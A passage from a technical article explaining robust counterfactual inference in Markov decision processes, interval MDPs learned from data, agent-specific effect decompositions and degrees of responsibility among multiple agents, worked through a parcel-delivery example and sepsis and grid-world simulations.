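Lally and colleagues removed this obstacle in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* by proving that only two rows of the tables affect the answer, the row for what the agent did and the row for the alternative. Their proof builds the tables one row at a time, starting with only the row for the observed state and action. To add a row, it splits each table into copies, one for each possible next state, and divides the table's probability among them. This leaves the totals for earlier rows unchanged.

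With two rows, the search reduces to a formula. Let p be the probability of the observed transition, and q the ordinary probability of the transition in question. The two can coincide at most as often as the rarer of them happens, and at least p + q − 1 of the time. Dividing by p gives

max(0, (p + q − 1)/p) ≤ P̃ ≤ min(1, q/p).

For the parcel, p is 0.5 and q is 0.8, which again gives limits of 0.6 and 1. Lally and colleagues also proved that these limits match those Li and Pearl published in 2024 for categorical outcomes.

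In this formula, the effect of causal uncertainty depends on how probable the observed transition was. If it was certain, both limits equal q and every SCM gives the same result. If it was rare, the range usually runs from 0 to 1. For example, if the observed transition had a probability of 0.05, the range is narrower only when q is below 0.05 or above 0.95. Rare events are often the ones people want explained, but the transition probabilities alone provide almost no information for explaining them.

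### Two assumptions that narrow the range

To narrow such ranges, Lally and colleagues exclude some SCMs. They require counterfactual stability, which Gumbel-max also satisfies, and add an assumption of their own, counterfactual monotonicity. It differs from the monotonicity that epidemiologists use and has two parts:

- the outcome that occurred must be at least as likely in the counterfactual as it ordinarily is under the alternative action;
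- an outcome that could have occurred but did not must be at most as likely as it ordinarily is under the alternative action.

Phone calls ordinarily work 80% of the time. The email got no answer although an answer was possible, so under monotonicity the chance that a call would have worked is at most 0.8, which narrows the range from 0.6–1 to 0.6–0.8. This rules out the model with opposite failures, in which a call always works when an email fails, but not the one with independent noise.

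Stability changes nothing here, because a call is more likely than an email to get an answer. Earlier, stability led to exactly 0.6 with two outcomes. The result differs here because Lally and colleagues apply stability only to what happened at each step, and treat each step separately. The email on the third day did get an answer, so stability implies that a call would have worked that day too. If the same equations hold every day, there are no days on which only an email works, and the chance for the first day is exactly 0.6. The published method doesn't carry this information from one day to another, so its range is wider than its assumptions require.

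### What justifies the assumptions

Lally and colleagues defend monotonicity with an example of a three-state process. From state 0, the process moves to states 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and in the recorded run it moved to state 1. They ask where it would have gone had it started in state 1 instead, which ordinarily leads to state 0 with probability 0.4 and to state 2 with probability 0.6. Depending on the compatible SCM, the counterfactual probability of each destination can be anything from 0 to 1, even with stability. The Gumbel-max model gives 0.35 for state 0 and 0.65 for state 2. Lally and colleagues find this unreasonable, because the recorded move gives no evidence about whether state 0 or state 2 is more likely. Monotonicity caps the two probabilities at 0.4 and 0.6, and since they must add up to 1, they must equal those caps.

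They also appeal to the Bayesian principle that observations should change beliefs, arguing that an outcome that was possible but did not occur is less likely elsewhere. But Bayes' rule doesn't require the change to go in this direction. An unanswered email may mean that the customer is on holiday, which makes an answered call less likely, or that the customer is away from the computer with a phone in hand, which makes it more likely. Monotonicity is reasonable when the same circumstances help or harm both actions, and only someone who knows the domain can judge whether they do.

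The assumptions of monotonicity and stability don't hold for the lamp refund. Given that the refund went wrong, monotonicity implies that refusing would also have gone wrong with a probability of at least 0.8. Adding stability raises this to 1, the same false answer that Gumbel-max gave. Without the two assumptions, the range is 0 to 1, which is true but uninformative. An explanation can therefore hold under every SCM in the chosen set and still be false if the assumptions exclude the true SCM.

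Lally and colleagues' method lets users drop either assumption, and they measured how much each narrows the ranges. In a grid task where moves often go astray, the average width was 0.65 without assumptions, 0.64 with stability and 0.55 with both. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, it was about 0.14 in all three cases. They conclude that the assumptions are not overly restrictive. But the averages leave out transitions with an upper limit of 0, including those that stability rules out altogether. A small average effect can also include a few drastic ones, as in the process with three states. An explainer can easily compute the range both ways, and should state the assumptions alongside any claim that holds only with them.

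### Learning an interval MDP from runs

The figures of 0.5 and 0.8 would in practice come from counting. An interval MDP records what the counts can support by giving each transition probability a lower and an upper bound. In their follow-up on statistical and causal uncertainty, Lally and colleagues learn one from recorded runs. For each state and action, they count how often the agent took that action there, m, and how often each next state followed, n. They then calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval, which contains every probability under which the count would not be too surprising:

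- at the lower end, a count of n or more out of m has a probability of α′/2;
- at the upper end, a count of n or fewer has a probability of α′/2.

Each interval misses the true probability in at most a share α′ of datasets. All the intervals must contain their true probabilities at the same time, so Lally and colleagues choose an overall error rate α and divide it evenly among the uncertain transitions to get α′. The chance that at least one interval misses is then at most α, the sum of these individual error rates.

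Suppose the shop has sent 100 emails, of which 50 failed, and made 100 calls, of which 80 worked. With α = 0.1, the interval for each action has an error rate of 0.05. The interval for success is the mirror image of the one for failure, so it doesn't need a separate share of α. Emails then fail with a probability between 0.40 and 0.60, and calls work with a probability between 0.71 and 0.87. Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler formula that Lally and colleagues considered, would give 0.36 to 0.64 for the emails.

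Larger tasks need more data because the error rate must be split among more transitions. If the shop's model had a thousand uncertain transitions, the same 100 emails would narrow the range only to 0.31–0.69.

The counterfactual formula divides by the probability of each transition in the recorded run, so the lower bound on that probability must be above zero. Lally and colleagues ensure this by giving every possible transition a minimum probability, usually 0.01. In the sepsis task they used 0.0001, because the rarest transition in the simulator has about that probability. Someone who has only data wouldn't know how low to set the minimum, and if it is too high, the intervals exclude the true probabilities.

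### Both uncertainties at once

Lally and colleagues then calculate the limits of each counterfactual probability over every MDP within the intervals and every SCM that fits each of those MDPs and satisfies the two assumptions. To keep the numbers round, let emails fail with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 and calls work with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9. After a failed email, a call would have worked with a probability of at least

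(0.4 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.4 = 0.25.

This limit applies when emails fail 40% of the time, calls fail 30% of the time, and calls fail only on days when emails do. A call would then have failed on three quarters of the days when an email did. The worst case has fewer failed emails because the rarer these failures are, the larger the share of them that can fall on days when calls fail too.

The upper limit is 0.9 because, under monotonicity, the answer can't exceed the ordinary success rate of calls, which is at most 0.9. Without monotonicity, the limit would be 1.

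| What the explainer knows | Chance that a call would have worked |
|---|---|
| Exact rates, no assumptions | 0.6 to 1 |
| Exact rates, stability and monotonicity | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| 1,000 emails and 1,000 calls, same assumptions | 0.52 to 0.82 |
| 100 emails and 100 calls, same assumptions | 0.25 to 0.9 |

If the shop knows the exact rates, it can claim that a call would more likely than not have worked. A thousand trials of each kind are just enough to support that claim, but a hundred are not.

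The calculation is harder when an action has more than two outcomes, because the probabilities in any one MDP must add up to 1 and so can't all be at their highest at once. Lally and colleagues proved that a single valid MDP attains each limit, except for some of the lower limits when the two actions share possible outcomes. In that case, they offer either an exact limit, which takes another optimisation, or a more cautious one, which can be calculated directly from a formula. They recommend the cautious limits. Using the exact ones changed at most 4.4% of transitions in any task, but raised the average time per run in the sepsis task from 141 to 1,430 seconds.

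If the intervals contain the true MDP, the counterfactual limits contain the true counterfactual probabilities, because the limits cover every MDP within the intervals. So if all the intervals are correct with at least 90% probability, all the counterfactual limits are too, provided that the two assumptions hold.

That 90% describes the procedure that collected the data, not the share of explanations that are true. A shop can explain thousands of runs from the same intervals. In at least 90% of possible datasets, all of those intervals will be correct, but in the rest, many of the explanations may be wrong together.

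### The fewest changes that would certainly have helped

Limits for single transitions don't yet tell anyone what the agent should have done over a whole run. Lally and colleagues therefore define a minimal robust counterfactual intervention. Given a run that earned less than a target λ, this is a policy that

- has an expected total reward of at least λ under every counterfactual MDP within the limits;
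- changes at most k of the recorded actions, however the replay goes;
- uses the smallest k for which such a policy exists.

The program that finds it adds a worst case to the method that Tsirtsis and colleagues used to find the best sequence with a few changes. Let V(s, t, k) be the highest expected reward that the agent can guarantee from state s at step t with k changes left. Working backwards from the end of the run, where V is 0, the program calculates

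V(s, t, k) = maxₐ min_P̃ [ R(s, a) + Σ P̃(s′ | s, a) V(s′, t + 1, k′) ],

where the sum runs over the next states s′. As before, repeating the recorded action keeps all the changes (k′ = k), and any other action uses one up (k′ = k − 1). This procedure is called pessimistic value iteration, because the minimum picks the least favourable probabilities that the limits allow. They are easy to find. Each next state first receives its lower limit, and the remaining probability goes to the worst next states, each up to its upper limit.

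In the recorded run, the parcel waited three days. With data from 100 emails and 100 calls, a call on either of the first two days has a 0.75 chance of failing in the worst case. Replacing the first email with a call then gives an expected wait of 1 + 0.75 × 2 = 2.5 days. Allowing another call on the second day reduces this to 1 + 0.75 × 1.75 = 2.31 days.

| What the explainer knows | No changes | One change | Two changes |
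|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rates | 3 | 1.8 | 1.56 |
| 1,000 emails and 1,000 calls | 3 | 1.97 | 1.72 |
| 100 emails and 100 calls | 3 | 2.5 | 2.31 |

The first row repeats the figures from the Gumbel-max replay because Gumbel-max happens to give the lowest chance of success here. So those figures were already robust to causal uncertainty, though the replay couldn't have shown this.

If the target is an expected wait of at most 2 days, one change guarantees it when the rates are known exactly or estimated from a thousand trials of each kind. With a hundred trials of each kind, even two changes don't guarantee it. The shop can still claim that a call on the first day would have shortened the expected wait by at least half a day, but it can't rule out that the call would have met the target, since in the best case one call gives an expected wait of 1.2 days.

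The same program can explain a success by searching for the fewest changes that would make even the best case fall short of the target. These changes show which actions the good result depended on. Lally and colleagues compare such sets of actions to actual causes, but note that their guarantee concerns the expected result rather than one exact replay.

### Do the ranges contain the truth?

Lally and colleagues tested the method in simulators, where they knew the true transition probabilities. The grid-navigation limits given earlier come from one of these simulators, GridWorld. In it, an agent crosses a four-by-four grid between opposite corners. It earns 100 at the goal, loses 100 if it enters a fire in the middle, and gets smaller rewards for being near the goal. A move goes in the chosen direction with a fixed probability and otherwise in a random one. The table compares an optimal policy's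 true expected reward with the limits on that reward, averaged over 100 runs of a worse policy.

| Data used | Moves reliable 90% of the time | Moves reliable 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 runs | 183 to 398 | −284 to 144 |
| 100,000 runs | 228 to 392 | −232 to 125 |
| 1,000,000 runs | 241 to 389 | −221 to 119 |
| Exact probabilities | 249 to 387 | −192 to 102 |
| True expected reward | 333 | −40 |

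Averaged over many recorded runs, a policy's counterfactual value should equal its true expected reward, so each range should contain that reward, and all of them do. The test could have exposed a serious mistake in the method, but wide ranges pass it easily, and it can't show that the limits for any particular run are correct. Gumbel-max passes a similar test.

The table also shows that chance in the world adds to causal uncertainty. When the transition probabilities are known exactly, the range is 138 points wide if moves are reliable and 294 if they aren't. In the less reliable grid, even exact probabilities don't determine whether the optimal policy would have ended with a gain or a loss.

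### How much a single model can mislead

In another experiment, Lally and colleagues compared robust policies with policies based on Gumbel-max, giving both methods the same 100,000 runs and the same intervals for the transition probabilities. They then calculated each policy's worst possible performance across all SCMs that satisfy their assumptions and fit the true MDP. The tasks included Frozen Lake, where an agent fetches a frisbee (+100) without falling into a hole (−100), and Aircraft, where it must avoid another plane.

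| Task | Robust policy, exact probabilities | Robust policy, learned from runs | Gumbel-max policy, learned from runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridWorld, 90% reliable | 283 | 283 | 227 |
| GridWorld, 40% reliable | −21.1 | −21.9 | −56.6 |
| Frozen Lake | 34.7 | 34.6 | −4.8 |
| Aircraft | −11.1 | −24.6 | −78.3 |

Learning from runs barely lowered the robust policies' scores in three of the four tasks. Their lead over Gumbel-max is expected, because the program chose them for their worst-case score, which is also what the comparison measures. The size of the lead is more informative. In Frozen Lake, someone who relied on Gumbel-max might say that certain changes would have improved a run, although under another compatible SCM the same changes would have lost points on average. The difference in Aircraft is less certain because the scores varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of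 344 and 408.

Lally and colleagues left the sepsis task out of this comparison because building the Gumbel-max intervals would have taken too long. In their earlier work, which used exact probabilities, the worst case averaged 1,660 for robust policies and −85 for Gumbel-max policies. In that simulation, the reward is 1,000 for discharging a patient and −1,000 for a death.

Robust policies aren't always better on average. In the earlier experiments, Lally and colleagues also drew SCMs at random instead of taking the worst one. For one sepsis run that ended in disaster, the Gumbel-max policy did better on average than the robust one, although neither reliably improved on the actual outcome. In the less reliable grid, the robust policy tended to repeat the recorded actions unless a change was guaranteed to help, while the Gumbel-max policy sometimes earned more and sometimes much less. A robust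 method may therefore yield no recommendation even when a good guess exists. That is appropriate for a claim about what would have happened, but an engineer looking for ideas to test may prefer the guess.

Gumbel-max also often understated how many actions had to change in the worst case, particularly in Aircraft and the more reliable grid. Lally and colleagues calculated the smallest number of changes that would be sufficient under each method for a range of targets. Their own method, learned from runs, gave slightly higher numbers than it would have with exact probabilities.

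### One fire and one patient

In one GridWorld run, the agent walked into the fire. When allowed one change, the program altered the agent's second move and sent it back towards the start. Most replays then avoided the fire, but none reached the goal. When allowed two changes, the program left the second move alone and altered the move that had led into the fire. Over 60% of replays then reached the goal. These figures come from an SCM that Lally and colleagues deliberately chose as an unfavourable case.

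The two results differ on which move to correct. The agent could have avoided the fire by changing only its second move, but the correction that would have taken it to the goal includes changing the move into the fire. Someone who asks which action was the mistake therefore has to specify what better outcome they have in mind and how many changes they will accept.

The sepsis simulation describes a patient by heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose. An agent can switch on or off antibiotics, ventilation and drugs that raise blood pressure. A patient dies if at least three of the four signs are outside the normal range. Lally and colleagues took a run in which the patient had deteriorated and sampled 200 replays for each number of changes allowed, again under an unfavourable SCM. With no changes, the patient deteriorated as before. As they allowed more changes, deaths fell and recoveries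 rose.

The sepsis and aircraft tasks have more states than the grids, so their intervals are wider, and the program could guarantee only somewhat lower rewards than with exact probabilities. Relying on these guarantees makes it safer to claim that the changes would have helped, but the program may change more treatments than the minimum needed, so a doctor should not conclude that every treatment on the list was a mistake.

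### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee covers only the possibilities in the model. Lally and colleagues assume that the explainer knows which next states can follow each action, and estimate only how likely they are. If a phone call might annoy a customer into cancelling the order, but nobody listed that outcome, every model in the set gives it a probability of zero. When the possible outcomes are unknown, they can be inferred from the data by assuming that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability, but the guarantee then depends on that minimum.

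The method also assumes that nothing hidden influences both the agent's choice and the result. In the earlier refund log, leaving suspicion out of the model leads to a wrong estimate. Of the 260 checked claims, 38 ended wrongly, which gives a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval of roughly 0.11 to 0.20. The rate if the agent had checked every claim is 0.06, well below that interval. Lally and colleagues used simulated runs with no hidden causes and name hidden causes in recorded data as a problem for future work.

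They also leave continuous and partially observable environments for later work. This excludes the refund agent, and it excludes most agents built on language models unless someone first reduces their conversations to a short list of states that recur often enough to count.

Finally, the worst case may not correspond to any possible world. When the MDP is known exactly, any combination of values within the limits for one step comes from a single SCM. This no longer holds when the MDP is uncertain, because the program limits each transition separately and may combine values from different MDPs. Suppose an explainer drops stability and monotonicity and asks what would have happened if the agent had phoned on all three days. The worst case assumes that emails fail 40% of the time for the first day, when the email failed, but 60% of the time for the third, when it worked. These assumptions contradict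 each other if the failure rate is the same every day.

The extra combinations only make the limits more cautious. A change that reaches the target in this exaggerated worst case also reaches it in every real case. But the program may fail to find a robust intervention even when one exists, so its failure is not evidence that the agent could not have done better. To claim that no sequence with k changes would have met the target, the explainer has to show that even the best case misses it.

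## Dividing an outcome among several agents and later events

When several agents share a task, most early actions affect the outcome only through what happens afterwards. Phoning the customer, for example, might have got the parcel out sooner, but only if the customer had answered, the warehouse had shipped the parcel and the courier had found the right door. A minimal robust intervention lists the actions to change, but a manager can't tell from the list whose response would have produced the improvement, or how much of it would have come from changed circumstances.

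### Total, direct and indirect effects

Suppose a support agent and a warehouse agent handle the parcel together, and it has to arrive by Friday. On day 1, the support agent emails or phones the customer, whose answer would supply a missing flat number. On day 2, both agents see whether the customer has answered. If so, the warehouse agent ships the parcel and the support agent pays for express delivery. If not, the warehouse agent holds the parcel and the support agent leaves it on standard delivery. A held parcel never arrives by Friday. Without the flat number, a shipped parcel arrives in time with probability 0.2 by standard delivery and 0.5 by express. With the number, it arrives in time by express with probability 0.9.

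In the recorded run, the support agent emailed, nobody answered, and the parcel stayed in the warehouse. As before, the chance that a call would have worked is between 0.6 and 1, depending on the structural causal model (SCM). The calculations below use 0.6 until the discussion turns to the noise model.

Let Y be 1 if the parcel arrives in time and 0 otherwise. The total counterfactual effect of an alternative action a in a recorded run τ is

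TCFE = E[Yₐ | τ] − τ(Y),

where Yₐ is the outcome after the intervention, with the run's noise and with everyone free to respond, and τ(Y) is the recorded outcome. For the phone call, this is 0.6 × 0.9 − 0 = 0.54.

A direct effect is the change in the outcome when the first action changes but the intermediate steps stay as recorded. An indirect effect is the change in the outcome when the first action stays as recorded but the intermediate steps change to what they would have been after the alternative. If the intermediate steps are the agents' later actions, the direct effect of phoning is 0, because the parcel stays in the warehouse even if the courier has the flat number. The indirect effect is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. In 60% of replays the agents ship by express, as they would have done after a successful call, but the courier still lacks the flat number.

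The two effects add up to 0.30, which is 0.24 less than 0.54. The difference comes from the combination, since the flat number matters only once the parcel is on its way.

### The effect that passes through chosen agents

The indirect effect covers both agents at once. To separate them, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, compare three versions of the run. In the first, the alternative action replaces the recorded one and everyone responds. The second is the recorded run. The third keeps the recorded first action, but a chosen group of agents, N, takes the later actions from the first version while all other agents take those from the second. The agent-specific effect is the difference in outcome between the third version and the record:

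ASE(N) = E[Y in the third version | τ] − τ(Y).

If N contains only the warehouse agent, the parcel leaves by standard delivery without a flat number, and the effect is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. If N contains only the support agent, the shop pays for express delivery of a parcel that never leaves, and the effect is 0. If N contains both agents, the effect is 0.30, as calculated above.

An older measure, the path-specific effect, switches off some arrows in the causal graph and lets the change travel along the rest. Triantafyllou and colleagues compared it with the agent-specific effect in a version of the sepsis simulator where an AI recommends treatments and a clinician can override them. They measured how much of the effect of changing the AI's recommendation came through the clinician. For a clinician who accepted every recommendation, the agent-specific effect was 0, but the path-specific effect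 was positive because it let the alternative treatment reach the patient directly and attributed the benefit to the clinician.

### Splitting the whole effect

In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024), Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues account for the whole total effect, including the part that direct and indirect effects miss. They start with the agent-specific effect of all agents together, and then ask what the outcome loses if the agents respond to the alternative action but the state does not. They call this the reverse state-specific effect:

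r-SSE = E[Y with the agents' new responses but the recorded first action | τ] − E[Yₐ | τ].

For the parcel, it is 0.30 − 0.54 = −0.24. The decomposition is then

TCFE = ASE(all agents) − r-SSE,

or 0.54 = 0.30 + 0.24. The proof adds and subtracts the same term, so the equation holds in every SCM, though the sizes of the parts may differ.

The next step divides the 0.30 between the two agents with the Shapley value, a rule from the theory of cooperative games. It adds agents to the group one at a time, notes how much each one raises the effect, and averages over all orders:

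φⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ ASE(S ∪ {j}) − ASE(S) ],

where n is the number of agents and S runs over the groups that don't contain agent j. Two agents can join in two orders. The warehouse agent adds 0.12 if it joins first and 0.30 if it joins second, so it gets 0.21. The support agent adds 0 or 0.18 and gets 0.09. The Shapley value is the only rule that hands out the whole effect, gives nothing to agents that add nothing, treats equal contributors equally, and makes each agent's score depend only on what it adds, never falling when it adds more.

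A different rule applies to the 0.24 that passes through the environment. Let Δ be the difference between the two outcomes whose averages define r-SSE. Triantafyllou and colleagues go through the states in time order and divide r-SSE among them in proportion to how much learning the noise at each state reduces the expected variance of Δ. For the parcel, Δ has a variance of 0.182. Learning whether the call would have worked reduces the expected variance to 0.144, and learning how the delivery would have gone removes the rest. The customer's answer therefore gets 21% of the 0.24, and the delivery gets 79%.

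| What carries the effect of phoning | Size | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse agent's response | 0.21 | 39% |
| Support agent's later response | 0.09 | 17% |
| Customer's answer (state after day 1) | 0.05 | 9% |
| Delivery (state after day 2) | 0.19 | 35% |
| Total | 0.54 | 100% |

The scores for states identify the states an explainer would need to know more about, which are not always the states through which the effect occurred. If the call had been certain to work, learning that it worked would not reduce the variance, so the customer's answer would get a score of 0, even though the flat number would matter just as much to the courier.

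### The grid world and the hospital

Triantafyllou and colleagues tried the decomposition in a grid world where a language-model planner tells two actors which objects to fetch and where to deliver them. In the recorded run, one actor obeyed an order to pick up a pink object. The researchers then forced it to take a green one, and the planner sent it to the green delivery point instead. Coloured cells along the way impose random penalties, which are much smaller for an actor carrying an object of the same colour.

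The published rewards, without discounting, imply that the switch to green gains between 11 and 51 points in total. The part that passes through the agents is a loss of at least 49 points, because the actor goes down the green route with a pink object in hand. The part that passes through the states is a gain that outweighs this loss. When the parts have opposite signs, expressing each as a percentage of the total means little.

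The actor that had switched objects received the agents' entire share of the effect. The other actor received none because it did not change its behaviour. The planner had changed its instruction but also received none, because an instruction affects the grid only when an actor follows it. When the researchers changed the planner's instruction instead of the actor's choice, the total effect was the same, but all of it passed through the actor's response rather than the states. So the scores show which agent carried out a change, but finding out which agent directed it requires looking at the messages between them.

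In the sepsis simulator, the researchers examined a failed treatment in which the clinician could have overridden the AI at step 10 and, instead of ventilation, given a drug that raises blood pressure. The treatment would then have succeeded with probability 0.82. The researchers attributed 0.374 of this to the override's effect on later decisions by the AI and the clinician, with the larger share through the AI, and 0.446 to its effect on the patient's state, nearly all of it at step 13.

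The researchers then took 600 failed treatments and found 8,728 alternative actions with a total effect of at least 0.8. The separate effects through the clinician and through the AI often did not add up to their joint effect, with discrepancies of up to 95%. The Shapley scores always add up, by construction. As the researchers made the clinician more trusting, the clinician's share fell, reaching zero when the clinician accepted everything. Because the researchers set the level of trust themselves, this result is a check on the measure, not a new finding about clinicians.

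In the earlier work on agent-specific effects, even with a fairly trusting clinician, nearly 40% of the changes to the AI's recommendations that would have had a large total effect would also have had an effect of more than 0.75 through the clinician. An auditor who looked only at the total effect might conclude that the AI had recommended the wrong treatment, when a different recommendation would have helped largely by prompting the clinician to act differently.

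### What changes with the noise model

Like other counterfactuals, agent-specific effects depend on the choice of SCM. To get a single number, Triantafyllou and colleagues assume that the noise terms are independent and that every variable satisfies noise monotonicity, meaning that a higher noise value never moves the variable down a fixed order of its values. Sinnott and colleagues recommend this ordered model for outcomes such as levels of severity, but here it must also apply to agents' choices. Choices between drugs have no natural order, and different orders can produce different counterfactuals from the same probabilities.

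For the parcel, noise monotonicity gives the value of 0.6 used so far. As this value rises from 0.6 to 1, the total effect rises from 0.54 to 0.90, the warehouse agent's part from 0.21 to 0.35, and the support agent's part from 0.09 to 0.15. Each agent's share of the total stays the same, so "The warehouse agent's response would have carried more of the effect than the support agent's" is a robust explanation.

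The shares are stable only because a held parcel is certain to be late, so the record gives no information about the delivery noise. Suppose instead that the warehouse agent ships every parcel, and that in the recorded run the parcel went by standard delivery without a flat number and came late. The late delivery is now evidence about the courier's day, and SCMs differ on what it implies for express delivery. Under noise monotonicity, 43% of the effect of phoning passes through the support agent's choice of express. Across all compatible SCMs, this share ranges from 38% to 71%. An explainer who reported 43% would tell the manager that most of the benefit comes from the flat number itself, which is false under some of the models.

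Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the sensitivity of agent-specific effects in a simulation where six agents move through a network and try to spread out evenly. They knew the true SCM, so they could measure errors. When their estimates of how often each agent moved at random were off by up to 0.05, the estimated effects were still fairly accurate. Assuming a wrong order for the agents' moves led to large errors, except when the order was the exact reverse of the right one. This exception is expected because reversing an order doesn't change which outcomes go together.

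In both sepsis studies, repeating the analysis with five more randomly chosen orders gave the same overall patterns. These patterns are averages, though, so the scores for one patient may still have changed a lot. All the orders also satisfy noise monotonicity, so the test leaves out the compatible SCMs that violate it.

### When two causes would each have been enough

Measuring the effect of a single action does not show who caused an outcome when someone else would have brought about the same result. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) retells a standard example. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Under the law's "but for" test, Suzy's throw is a cause only if the bottle would have survived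 without it. The bottle would have shattered anyway, so by this test her throw was not a cause.

Halpern and Pearl's theory of actual causation repairs the test by letting the explainer hold other facts as they were. In its latest version, a set of events A is an actual cause of an outcome if

- A and the outcome both happened;
- changing A would have prevented the outcome, with some other variables held at the values they actually had;
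- no smaller part of A meets the first two conditions.

Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed, the bottle survives when Suzy doesn't throw, so her throw was a cause. Billy's throw was not a cause. If both rocks had hit at the same instant, neither throw alone would count as the cause, but the two together would.

Dividing responsibility is also harder when agents observe and respond to one another. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) gives an example in which a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's water. An assassin sees this and poisons the wine instead, and the victim dies. Halpern and Pearl's definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause, because the victim would have lived if the antidote had been in the wine and the assassin had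 still poisoned the wine. But if the bodyguard had put the antidote in the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water, so the bodyguard could not have saved the victim.

Their own definition takes account of what each agent knew. It uses decentralised POMDPs, in which each agent has its own observations and acts on an "information state", a summary of what it has seen. The explainer looks for a smallest set of actions that, if changed, would have prevented the outcome, with all other agents still following their policies. An action in this set is part of the cause if its agent would have had the same information in the changed run as in the real one. Otherwise, the action is only a "contingency", a further change needed to prevent the outcome. In the example, changing the assassin's action is enough, so the bodyguard is not part of any cause.

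### From causes to degrees of responsibility

Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a simple measure of an agent's degree of responsibility. If a cause and its contingency together contain k actions, and m of the actions in the cause are the agent's, the degree is m/k. If there are several causes, the agent's degree is the largest of these values. Suzy and Billy each have a degree of 1/2 if their rocks hit at the same time.

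This measure can reward persistence in wrongdoing. Suppose an assassin poisons a glass at the first opportunity and would otherwise have done so at the second. Saving the victim requires changing both actions, the second as a contingency, so the assassin's degree is 1/2. An assassin who would have given up after the first opportunity has a degree of 1. Triantafyllou and colleagues remove the difference by leaving an agent's own contingencies out of k, which gives both assassins a degree of 1. They also let the explainer average over many causes:

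degree = Σ_c b_c (m_c / k_c) / Σ_c b_c,

where c runs over the causes with their contingencies and alternatives, and b_c is the weight each one receives.

The choice of weights affects how responsibility is divided. The researchers analysed a card game in which a team of two agents drew 0–0 after five rounds, and found 19 combinations of cause, contingency and alternative that would have led to a win. As they counted more of the detail in these combinations, most of the responsibility moved from one agent to the other, although the record and the SCM stayed the same. In larger tests on 250 games, the researchers corrected causes from the older definitions that broke their rules about information and minimal sets. The corrections changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by a maximum total of 50% to 112%, depending on the method. These results show that the degrees depend heavily on the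 definition, but they don't establish that the researchers' definition is right.

The allowance for information is also narrower than it may sound. An agent doesn't answer for what it would have done with different information, but it can be responsible whether or not it could have foreseen the harm. The agent that refunded the lamp could not see the earlier payment without checking. Its degree of responsibility is still 1, because it could have prevented the loss by refusing, with the same information it had at that moment. Chockler and Halpern use a separate concept, blame, for judgements that depend on what the agent believed.

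The effect decomposition is one way to make such a judgement. In the sepsis case, the clinician might reasonably have predicted how a drug would affect the patient, but not how a new version of the AI would respond. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest leaving out the part of the effect that passes through the AI. The clinician would then bear 73.5% of the blame for the decision at step 10.

### One number or a range

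All these degrees assume that the explainer knows the run's noise. When the noise is unknown, Triantafyllou and Radanovic infer it with a Gumbel-max model, calculate the degrees for many samples of it, and average the results. They report that even unlimited computing time may not produce a good approximation if the record contains too little information about the noise.

For the held parcel, averaging in this way gives the support agent a degree of responsibility of 0.60 and the warehouse agent 0.35. In some samples a phone call alone would have been enough, in some the warehouse agent could have succeeded just by shipping, and in others both agents would have had to act on day 2. Across all compatible SCMs, the support agent's average is between 0.60 and 0.95 and the warehouse agent's is between 0.35 and 0.45. The ranges don't overlap, so by this measure the support agent was more responsible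 for the late parcel, whichever compatible SCM is right.

Recent work on responsibility still tends to produce single numbers, or a yes or no. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) studies a rule under which an agent is responsible only if it had a strategy that would have guaranteed a better outcome. If each of two factories can kill the fish in a river on its own, neither can guarantee that the fish survive, so under this rule neither is responsible when the fish die.

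Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, assign each agent a degree of responsibility. In one example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and crash because neither brakes. If they had braked, the first would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. Even if both had braked, they would have crashed with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, so the cars share only 0.88 of responsibility. The Shapley value gives 0.64 to the first car, which had the better chance of stopping, and 0.24 to the second.

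These scores compare strategies from the start without replaying a particular run. They depend only on the transition probabilities, so statistical uncertainty affects them but causal uncertainty doesn't. If a is the first car's chance of failing to stop and b the second's, the two scores are (1 − a)(1 + b)/2 and (1 − b)(1 + a)/2. With a between 0.1 and 0.3 and b between 0.5 and 0.7, the first car's score is between 0.53 and 0.77 and the second's is between 0.17 and 0.33, so the first car is more responsible throughout these ranges. But the scores would be the same if the recorded crash had happened on a patch of ice where neither car could have stopped.

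*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) divides the gap between a team's expected reward and the best it could have achieved among its agents as blame. When an explainer knows only a range of policies the agents might have, the paper requires that no agent receive more blame than it would if the policies were fully known. This requirement is called Blackstone consistency, after the jurist who preferred letting the guilty go free to punishing the innocent. An explainer can meet it by giving each agent the lowest blame it would receive under any combination of policies in that range, though this may leave some of the team's failure unassigned. In the paper's experiments, the methods that assigned the most total blame were typically also the least robust to uncertainty about the policies.

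The same caution could be applied when the SCM is unknown. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose using bounds on counterfactual probabilities in their decomposition, but they leave this to future work and warn that the parts might no longer add up to the whole. In the second version of the parcel example, the support agent's choice of express would get at least 38% of the effect and the flat number at least 29%. The remaining third would be assigned to neither until more was known about how deliveries fail.

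## Confidence estimates over the steps of a language-model agent

Bounds like these require a list of the states an agent can be in and data on how often each state leads to another. These are rarely available for language-model agents. Researchers instead try to measure how confident such an agent was at each step and about the whole run, then check how often agents with that much confidence succeed.

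### Where the doubt comes from

Lin and colleagues sort an agent's uncertainty into five sources and pair each with a response. The examples here come from the refund case.

| Source | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
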